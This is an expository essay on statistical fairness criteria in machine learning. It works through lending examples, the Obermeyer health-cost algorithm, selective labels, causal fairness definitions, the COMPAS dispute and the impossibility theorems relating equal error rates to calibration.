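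Hardt and colleagues offer no evidence on whether lenders would invest in better data. A lender would spend no more on data than the constraint costs it, and nothing if it had a cheaper way to comply. Meta's experience suggests that companies may find one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta had built to comply with a legal settlement. In tests with real ads, the system improved the figures that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs. The settlement concerned who sees an ad rather than error rates, but like the constraint on lenders, it did not stop a company from closing a gap by reducing what people received.

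### Levelling down

In the lending example, the bank satisfied equal opportunity most cheaply by lowering group A's true positive rate to B's. This meant refusing another 180 creditworthy applicants in A without benefiting anyone in B.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down", a term from an old philosophical debate about equality. They object to making the better-off group worse off just to make two numbers match, when this does nothing to help the other group. Their main example is a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which means more unnecessary scans, until further false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can equalise the two rates only by missing more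 cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

The cause is the combination of an equality constraint with the aim of keeping accuracy high. A classifier's predictions are least certain near its threshold, so changing those decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore usually means changing such decisions in both groups, improving results for one and worsening them for the other. Improving results only for the worse-off group would mean reversing decisions based on more certain predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of the Fairlearn library with slightly deeper decision trees, and the better-off group did worse under all three metrics they tried. They saw the same pattern in a credit example from IBM's toolkit. Developers can easily miss this, because fairness reports often give only the gap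 between groups, not the rate in each. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also found cases in which optimal decisions under a fairness constraint left some subgroups significantly worse off.

In these toolkit examples, unlike the lending example, the worse-off group gained something. Who bears the burden depends partly on the sizes of the groups. If group B had fewer than 920 applicants, with the same error rates, the bank would make the fewest errors by raising B to 90% and leaving A alone. It also depends on how much each kind of error costs. If a default loses three times what a repaid loan earns, the bank prefers to raise B only when B has fewer than about 143 applicants.

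Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate that every group must reach. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that can impose such minimums, such as a true positive rate of at least 70% for every group in a set of skin images. In the lending example, a minimum of 70% would change nothing because both groups already meet it. A minimum of 80% would require the bank to reverse a third of its refusals in group B. The table compares the 80% minimum with the two ways of reaching equal opportunity, counting profit as 1 for each repaid loan and −3 for each default.

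| | Creditworthy refused in A | Creditworthy refused in B | Defaulters approved | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 90 | 180 | 240 | 510 |
| Equal opportunity, A lowered to 70% | 270 | 180 | 213 | 410 |
| Equal opportunity, B raised to 90% | 90 | 60 | 560 | −330 |
| Minimum of 80% in each group | 90 | 120 | 400 | 90 |

The minimum rate makes the bank bear the cost, which was the point of the incentive argument. It also produces fewer errors than levelling A down, 610 against 663. But the bank makes less than a quarter of the profit it would have made by levelling down, so it would be unlikely to choose the minimum rate voluntarily. If it had scores instead of only yes-or-no decisions, it could approve the strongest of B's refused applicants and lose much less.

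Somebody has to set the minimum rate, and in the example the choice between 70% and 80% decides whether anyone in B benefits. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify what has to reach the minimum, and that a threshold criterion can still leave people worse off in every group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) adds that scarcity can force some levelling down. If the bank had money for only the 1,470 loans it now makes, each extra loan in B would mean one fewer in A. The complaint about pointless sacrifice would not apply to that loss, because somebody else would gain from it.

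### What happens to borrowers afterwards

Under the minimum rate of 80%, the bank lends to 60 more people in group B who will repay and 160 more who will default. So far, defaults have counted only as a loss to the bank, but they also harm the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness criteria leave the group they are meant to protect better off once borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

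In their model, a repaid loan raises a person's credit score and a default lowers it, while a refusal has no effect. If a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, as in their simulation, a borrower with repayment probability ρ can expect a change of

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ).

This is positive when ρ is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only to people whose ρ is above 80%. It therefore refuses people whose ρ is between two thirds and 80%, who would on average gain from a loan. A criterion that makes the bank lend to them raises the group's mean score. If the bank also lends to people much further down the scale, the defaults outweigh the gains and the mean falls. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the mean "active harm". They prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes it if, as here, the loss from a default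 is larger relative to the gain from repayment for the bank than for the borrower.

Equal opportunity and demographic parity can both cause harm by leading a bank to lend too freely to the disadvantaged group. The risk is greatest when that group is small, because the bank then gives up little profit on it and can keep its preferred policy for the majority. The same conditions that make levelling down unlikely therefore encourage excessive lending. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if the bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other but already approves a larger share of its members who would repay, for instance because the group is very unequal and its creditworthy members are easy to identify.

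Liu and colleagues' simulation used the same credit scores as the 2016 study but compared only black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's mean score. Equal opportunity did not lower it, and had about the same effect as maximising profit. When the ratio was ten to one, neither criterion lowered the group's mean score. The simulation gives less cause for concern about equal opportunity than the theorems do.

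The results are worse in the lending example. With the same changes in score, the bank's original decisions raise group B's mean by about 11 points. A minimum rate of 80% lowers it by 5 points, and raising B's true positive rate to 90% lowers it by about 21. Only 27% of the people in B whom the bank had refused would repay, so if the bank lends to a random selection of them, most will default. If the bank instead lowers A's true positive rate to match B's, it harms A but B keeps its 11-point gain, so by this measure B does better than when the bank tries to help it.

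But a mean score is a narrow measure of welfare. It doesn't show what people do with the money, or that 60 or 120 creditworthy people in B finally get a loan. Liu and colleagues also show that the case for fairness criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, because it is then lending that group too little to begin with. They suggest that when a bank can predict the effects of loans reasonably well, it should stop comparing groups and choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's mean score without losing more than a fixed amount of profit. This is close to Kasy's proposal to judge decisions by their effects on people's welfare.

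In November, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) returned to the same model and data in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asking when a fairer policy is also better for the lender once applicants come back for a second loan. On average, the lender neither gains nor loses money on a first loan to someone at its break-even point. If that person repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Profits from second loans can therefore cover the losses from lending slightly below the break-even point.

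They simulated 500,000 applicants and measured fairness by rejection rates. One version of their criterion reduces the rejection rate of the worse-off group and never lowers another group's acceptance rate. When a repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150, the lender could cut the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580, leave the threshold for white applicants alone, and have losses no higher than under the profit-maximising policy. The more a repayment raised scores, the further the threshold could fall. The other version, which penalises the gap between the groups, also levelled down. It harmed white applicants by raising their threshold, from about 600 to 700 at one setting. Because they made up 88% of the simulated population, the lender's losses on them outweighed its gains on Black applicants, and it did best by giving fairness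 no weight.

Both studies of delayed impact are simulations that assume how scores change, and neither followed real borrowers after a lender changed its policy. Their assumptions differ even for refusals, which lower a score by 50 points in most of the 2026 simulations but have no effect in the 2018 model. A lender would have to measure these effects among its own customers before relying on either result.

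Valdrighi and colleagues also found that the usual measures can improve while borrowers' prospects get worse. In an extreme case where scores could only fall, looser lending to Black applicants led to more defaults and made the group less creditworthy. The lender's accuracy rose because more of its later refusals were correct. A measure like equal opportunity, which counts only refusals of people who would repay, can mislead in a similar way. If a refusal damages people's prospects more than a default would, a lender can reduce wrongful refusals by refusing more people, since some of them will no longer be creditworthy when they next apply.

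## The recorded outcome as the measure of who is qualified

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people who have the same recorded outcome, so the record determines who counts as deserving approval. If the record shows that an applicant defaulted, neither criterion counts a refusal as a wrong to that applicant. Hardt and colleagues themselves had doubts about relying on the record. They proved that even a perfectly accurate record can leave open whether a score is fair, and warned that many records are inaccurate.

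### Two scenarios that no oblivious measure can tell apart

Their proof compares two imaginary lenders. In Scenario I, the lender knows two things about each applicant. One is a stand-in for the group, such as the language spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession, which adds no information about repayment once the group is known. The other is the applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. In Scenario II, the lender knows only the applicant's wealth. Wealth differs between the groups, but applicants with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, whatever their group.

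The construction codes the two groups as A = 1 and A = −1, each with half of the applicants, and codes repayment as Y = 1 and default as Y = −1. Scenario I then has three parts:

- The stand-in is X₁ = A.
- The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), so 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other.
- Financial activity is X₂ = Y plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

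The most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂, and an applicant with that score repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2R*)).

Scenario II starts with wealth, X₃. For each member of group A, wealth comes from a bell curve centred on A + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), and otherwise from one centred on A − 1. The chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)), and the most accurate score is R* = X₃.

In Scenario I, a repayer's score is A + 1 plus noise and a defaulter's is A − 1 plus noise. Scenario II has the same two bell curves in the same proportions, and the same formula links the score to repayment, so group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. If each lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, both approve 97.7% of repayers in the first group and 50% in the second. They also approve 50% of defaulters in the first group and 2.3% in the second.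 Any oblivious measure, including demographic parity and predictive parity, must therefore give the same result for both lenders.

Yet the two lenders treat people very differently. In Scenario I, two applicants with the same middling financial record (X₂ = 0) get scores of 1 and −1, and the lender approves one and refuses the other because of their ancestry. Hardt and colleagues call this a kind of profiling. The remedy is to ignore the stand-in and score everyone by X₂, which satisfies equalized odds. In Scenario II, the lender already ignores the group and looks only at what determines repayment. To satisfy equalized odds, it must replace X₃ with X₃ − A, so a member of the richer group needs two more units of wealth than a member of the poorer group to get the same score. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

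One could defend such a correction, for instance if the difference in wealth came from past injustice. But the defence depends on knowing that Scenario II is the true one, which we cannot learn from the error rates or from the features alone. Since X₃ = X₁ + X₂, a dataset with all three features fits both scenarios, and we can tell them apart only by knowing what the features mean or what causes what. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation of their criteria is a reason to investigate, but that neither violating nor meeting the criteria settles whether a predictor is fair.

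### When the record measures the wrong thing

In both scenarios Y is at least correct, but it was not in a famous case from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The program predicts each patient's costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

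The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The score looked fair as a prediction of cost, since Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But it did not look fair as a prediction of illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All of them had insurance, but Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination keep Black patients from getting care, and that the program wrongly treated their lower spending as a sign of better health.

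The count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, so it could miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor. But laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

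They compared patients with equal scores and did not compute error rates. An error-rate audit that used high spending as the outcome Y would have missed the same problem, because it would have counted a sick patient with low spending as someone the program was right to pass over.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same information, changing only the outcome each one predicted, to find out how much that choice matters. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

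| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the other outcomes fairly well, so an ordinary accuracy check would do little to reveal that the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Doctors' judgement corrected little of this disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

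The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a fairness constraint.

Later researchers have often re-examined this case, mostly using a synthetic copy of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed, but the score underestimated the sickest third of the records by 0.78 conditions and overestimated the rest. This hurt Black patients more, because nearly half of their records were in that third,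 compared with a third of white patients' records. Within that third, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. When Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the outcome, predicting health instead of cost shrank the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions and left a gap of 0.13. They point out that such an audit is possible only if a better outcome has been recorded, since an audit against spending cannot show that spending is the wrong measure.

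Using the wrong outcome also undermines the advice to train the most accurate score available and repair it afterwards. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared simple and complex models trained to predict future costs, and tested how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some predictors could make the score both more accurate about health and more equitable. A plausible reason is that extra predictors help a model capture everything that affects spending, including poor access to care.

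Correcting for the error afterwards is hard because it can differ from person to person. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that when spending was used as a substitute for illness, the error rates differed substantially between patients in the care programme and those outside it. Choosing a better outcome at the start looks more promising. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing candidate outcomes and found that it could pick the one that caused the least bias using only 1,024 patients, although someone still has to propose the candidates and record them.

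### Wrong records in the lending example

A bank's records can be wrong in a similar way. Suppose the bank charges group B more than group A for the same loan, and 120 of B's 600 recorded defaulters would have repaid on A's terms. After the bank adjusts its decisions to satisfy equalized odds, it approves a third of the recorded defaulters, including 40 of these 120.

| Group B after the repair | By the record | On fair terms |
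|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 720 |
| of whom approved | 450 | 490 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 68% |

The bank's audit shows 75% in both groups. If A's records are correct, the real gap is seven points, and it hurts people in the group that the repair was supposed to help.

The real rate of 68% is an average of B's recorded true positive and false positive rates, weighted by 600 and 120. Any useful model has a higher true positive rate than false positive rate. So when creditworthy people are recorded as defaulters, and the model approves them at the same rate as others recorded as defaulters, an audit will always overstate how often the model approves the group's creditworthy members.

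Predicting the record more accurately widens the gap that the audit misses. A model that predicted it perfectly would approve B's 600 recorded repayers and refuse the 120 other qualified applicants. The audit would show a 100% approval rate among recorded repayers in both groups, but B's real rate among qualified applicants would be 83%, making the gap 17 points instead of seven. Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, but this holds only if the record is a sound measure of who is qualified.

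### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even if all of a bank's records are correct, it has no repayment records for the people it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the original lending example, the bank would know that it approved 810 good payers in group A and 420 in group B, but not that it refused another 90 in group A and 180 in group B. It could therefore check demographic parity and predictive parity, but not equal opportunity or equalized odds.

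A lender cannot test its own decisions for equal opportunity using only the applicants it accepted. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap measured this way is always zero. Everyone in the data was accepted, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group.

The mistake is harder to notice when a bank tests a new model on its old borrowers. Suppose the model would approve 90% of the known repayers in each group, but only 30% of the good payers whom the bank used to refuse. The test would show a 90% approval rate for both groups. But among all good payers, the model would approve 756 of 900 in A, or 84%, and 432 of 600 in B, or 72%. The rate is lower in B because the bank used to refuse a larger share of B's good payers.

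Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that the 2016 repair can inherit this problem. They simulated 100,000 loan applicants from two groups of equal size, described by their bank accounts and missed payments, and kept the outcomes only for those whom an earlier policy had approved. They then chose group thresholds to satisfy equal opportunity on the approved cases. For every threshold they set for the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher than it would have been if they had used everyone's outcomes. If a lender has approved only the strongest applicants from one group, that group's known repayers have high scores, and a threshold that most of them pass excludes many repayers whom the lender never approved. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the unfairness that remains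 after the repair falls on the same group as before.

Lenders often fill the gap by estimating what refused applicants would have done, a practice called reject inference. Errors in these estimates pass into the fairness metric. For equal opportunity, Valdrighi and colleagues derive

measured rate = true rate × (1 − rε/φ).

Here r is the share of the group that the bank refuses, ε is the average error of its estimates for those people (predicted minus actual repayment), and φ is the share of the whole group that it counts as repayers. The more the bank underestimates repayment among the people it refused, the higher its measured true positive rate and the fairer its refusals look. In group B the bank refuses 660 people, of whom 180 would repay. If it estimates that only 120 would, it measures a true positive rate of 420 out of 540, or 78%, when the real rate is 70%. If it estimated 47, it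 would measure 90% and seem to satisfy equal opportunity.

Good estimates require that, among applicants with the same recorded features, those who were refused are as likely to repay as those who were approved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails if loan officers acted on something they noticed but did not write down. An automated lender has no such officers, but if it refuses everyone below a fixed threshold, it has no borrowers who resemble the people it refused and has to extrapolate.

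The direct remedy is to lend to some of the refused applicants at random. Lending to a tenth of the 660 in group B would reveal about 18 good payers, but about 48 borrowers would default. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cheaper method, an algorithm that gives more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people now being refused and encourages the lender to try lending where it knows little. In partly simulated environments, it did about as well as an algorithm given every outcome.

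No estimation method can determine which people should be counted. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) discusses whether an audit of a hiring system should cover one company's applicants or everyone who applies for similar jobs. If a bank's reputation keeps good payers in group B from applying, they will not appear among the applicants it refuses.

### Causal definitions as an alternative

If statistics of group, outcome and decision cannot separate the two scenarios, a natural response is to define fairness in terms of causes. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed the best-known definition, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

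Pr{Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a} = Pr{Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a}.

Ŷ(a′) is the decision that this person, who is in group a, would have received as a member of group a′. The person's income, address and job might also have been different, so working out that decision can require changing more than the group entry in their file. The definition does not use the recorded outcome, so it does not depend on that outcome being accurate.

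Kusner and Loftus explain what such a test involves in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). In one example, a person's country of origin influences their religion, and country, religion and type of work all influence whether they get a visa. An algorithm that considered only type of work would be counterfactually fair with respect to religion, because in this model religion has no effect on work.

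Counterfactual fairness does not match the intuitive distinction between the two scenarios. The wealth score in Scenario II violates it if group membership affects wealth. If membership also affects who repays in Scenario I, even the score based on financial activity alone, which had seemed fair, violates it.

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) comes closer. It divides the gap in error rates into three parts, which come from direct use of the group, features the group affects, and shared causes. In Scenario I, the gap comes from the stand-in, which is identical to the group, while in Scenario II it passes through wealth. The division explains why the two cases seem different, but somebody still has to decide whether wealth is an acceptable reason for a gap. The method also conditions on the recorded outcome, as equalized odds does, so a wrong record remains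 a problem.

Both definitions need a causal model, which data alone cannot supply. Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that, as with the two scenarios, the records in their visa example could look exactly the same if religion had no influence on the visa. The modeller has to rely on experiments, expert knowledge and assumptions about unmeasured factors. Experiments can answer only part of the question. A researcher can change the name on a patient's file and see whether the recommended treatment changes, but few other aspects of ethnicity are so easy to vary. It is also disputed whether race can be separated from everything that goes with it.

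Causal reasoning is most useful for narrower questions about the record. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model to estimate what loan repayment would be without discrimination, for example by employers who refuse to hire disabled people. In the lending example, the bank could offer group A's terms to randomly chosen borrowers in group B and see how many fewer default. This would show roughly how many people the record misclassifies, at least among borrowers, though it would not identify those 120 people.

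Even without an experiment, the bank can calculate how many wrong records would change its conclusion. Kusner and Loftus recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for influences that nobody can observe, such as racism in a jury. Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of five points after the repair and approves misrecorded applicants as often as other recorded defaulters. The real gap then exceeds five points once about 82 of B's 600 recorded defaulters, or 14%, would have repaid on fair terms.

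## Equal error rates against predictions that mean the same in every group

Even if a bank's records are accurate, there are two ways to test whether it treats the groups equally. One is whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. The other is whether people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they are in. Both tests seem reasonable, but a bank can seldom pass both when the groups repay at different rates. This conflict became widely known through a program for predicting crime.

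### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will reoffend. The score is based on questions about topics like earlier arrests, housing and work, but not race. Many American courts consult it when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

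| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 532 of 1,522 (35.0%) | 461 of 1,600 (28.8%) |

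Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to be rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

Crime researchers usually count reoffending as the positive case, so a false positive is a higher-risk rating for someone who does not reoffend. In the lending example, this corresponds to refusing a loan to someone who would repay it. If a low-risk rating counts as the favorable outcome, ProPublica's main complaint was that COMPAS violated equal opportunity. 55% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend got a low-risk rating, compared with 77% of the white defendants who did not.

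Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, a property called predictive parity. Flores and colleagues appealed instead to calibration, showing that similar shares of Black and white defendants reoffended at each point on the scale. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes the two replies. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was judging the program by its usefulness to judges, and that the program looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classed as future criminals.

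Both sides' figures are open to question. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the last two rows of the table, but it has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica complained about. Northpointe's reply works better for the higher-risk rating than for the low one, since Black defendants with a low rating reoffended somewhat more often than white defendants with the same rating. Chouldechova also found a large gap in error rates at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics thought too low.

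### Why the two tests conflict

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate and PV (predictive value) the share of approved applicants who repay. Out of all applicants in the group, a share p·TPR would repay and get a loan, and a share (1 − p)·FPR would default and get a loan. Therefore

PV = p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR].

The same relation is easier to read as odds:

PV / (1 − PV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

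The left side is the number of repaid loans for each default. On the right, p/(1 − p) is the number of repayers for each defaulter among all applicants, and TPR/FPR is how many times as likely a repayer is to be approved as a defaulter. Group A has three repayers for each defaulter, and its TPR/FPR is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Multiplying these gives 6.75 repaid loans for each default, so 87.1% of its loans are repaid. Group B has one repayer for each defaulter and a TPR/FPR of 3.5, so 77.8% of its loans are repaid.

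Equalized odds requires the multiplier to be the same in both groups, so if the groups' overall odds of repayment differ, the odds among approved applicants must differ too. After the repair, both multipliers are 2.25. Repayment among the approved stays at 87.1% in A, where the bank withdrew approvals at random, but falls to 69.2% in B. The repair closes both gaps in error rates but nearly doubles the gap in repayment, from 9 percentage points to 18.

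The bank could instead equalise repayment rates among approved applicants. With only yes-or-no decisions, it cannot pick out the better risks among those it approved in B, so it would have to lower A's rate to B's 77.8%. To do that, it would reverse 195 of A's 270 refusals at random, and 130 of these new borrowers would default. The true positive rates would then be 97% in A and 70% in B, and the false positive rates 83% and 20%. A bank can thus reach predictive parity by making worse decisions, just as it can with equal opportunity.

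In Broward County there were 1.06 reoffenders for each non-reoffender among Black defendants and 0.65 among white defendants. A higher-risk rating could be about equally reliable for both groups only if it multiplied the odds of reoffending by less for Black defendants, and it did, by 1.61 against 2.23. Suppose COMPAS had matched its overall averages in both groups, so that 61% of those rated higher risk reoffended and 37% of reoffenders got a low rating. The identity implies that it would still have rated 42% of Black non-reoffenders and 26% of white non-reoffenders as higher risk, leaving most of the gap that ProPublica found.

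### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova derived the conflict from this identity. If two groups have different base rates and a classifier satisfies predictive parity, its false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Changing the threshold does not remove the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, where the gap in error rates remains at every threshold.

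The theorem rules out combining predictive parity with equalized odds, but not with equal opportunity. With true positive rates of 70% in both groups and false positive rates of 60% in A and 20% in B, the bank would satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity, but it would approve defaulters in A at three times the rate in B.

Besides equal base rates, the usual exception in accounts of the theorem is a perfectly accurate classifier. The identity allows a little more, since it is enough that nobody gets an undeserved yes. A bank that approves half the repayers in each group and no defaulters has the same true positive rate, the same false positive rate and the same predictive value in both. (So does a classifier with equal false positive rates whose every yes is wrong, but nobody would want one.)

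Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people given a score of s, a share s has Y = 1.
- Balance for the positive class: people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with Y = 0 have the same average score in each group.

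Their theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The lending example is enough to show why. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who repay. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so

900y + 300x = 900 (group A),

600y + 600x = 600 (group B).

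The second equation gives x = 1 − y. Putting this into the first gives y = 1 and x = 0, so every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. With equal base rates, the two equations would be equivalent and allow other solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for choosing between applicants.

The result holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as well as a program's. It also has an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. How near they must be depends on how far the score may depart from the conditions. The approximate version matters in practice because no real score meets any of the conditions exactly. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)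 therefore treats miscalibration as a matter of degree, measured by how much outcomes differ between groups at the same score.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists proofs that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration, and that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. To avoid this conflict, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

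McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, shows that if a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the gap in approval rates between groups equals the gap in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the lending example, the approval gap is 25 points times 5/12, or 10.4 points, down from 32.5 before the repair. Unless its decisions are perfect or useless, a bank that satisfies equalized odds must treat the groups as more alike than its records show. People who trust the records will see this as a distortion, but those who blame past injustice for the difference may welcome it.

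Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over the others. They concluded that outside the special cases, critics can always find some natural reason to call a score biased. Green and Hu, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, deny that a conflict between statistics means fairness is impossible. A less radical response is to question whether fairness requires all the conflicting conditions.

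### Different error rates under a single threshold

Suppose the bank's original decisions came from a four-value score that was calibrated in both groups, and the bank applied the same 50% threshold to everyone.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 840 | 320 | Approve |
| 60% | 90 | 220 | Approve |
| 40% | 180 | 240 | Refuse |
| 20% | 90 | 420 | Refuse |

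These numbers reproduce the original results exactly, including true positive rates of 90% and 70%. Yet the bank treats applicants the same way if they have the same chance of repaying. The error rates differ only because the groups are spread differently over the scores. Most repayers in A have a score of 90%, far above the threshold, while many repayers in B have scores of 40% or 20%. The example also shows that a calibrated score need not satisfy predictive parity, since a larger share of B's approved applicants have a score of 60%.

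Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their view, the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern people at the margin, who barely qualify or barely fail. If the weakest applicant approved in one group is a worse risk than the weakest approved in the other, the bank is applying a double standard. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, so they can differ even when the standard is the same.

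To equalise the true positive rates with this score, the bank would have to apply different standards to A and B. One of the least error-prone ways is to refuse all 90 people in A with a 60% chance of repaying and approve 210 of the 240 people in B with a 40% chance. Both true positive rates would then be 84%, and errors would rise from 510 to 570. That is far fewer than the 663 errors of the blind draw, but the people the bank newly refuses in A are more likely to repay than those it newly approves in B.

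Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the problem using their own estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They assume that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, so a court should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. The best way to equalise false positive rates is then to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence of the paper swaps these thresholds, but the consequences they then describe fit only this order.) The court would detain white defendants who pose little danger and release Black defendants who pose more. Since most violence happens between people who know each other, Black communities would suffer most of the resulting crime.

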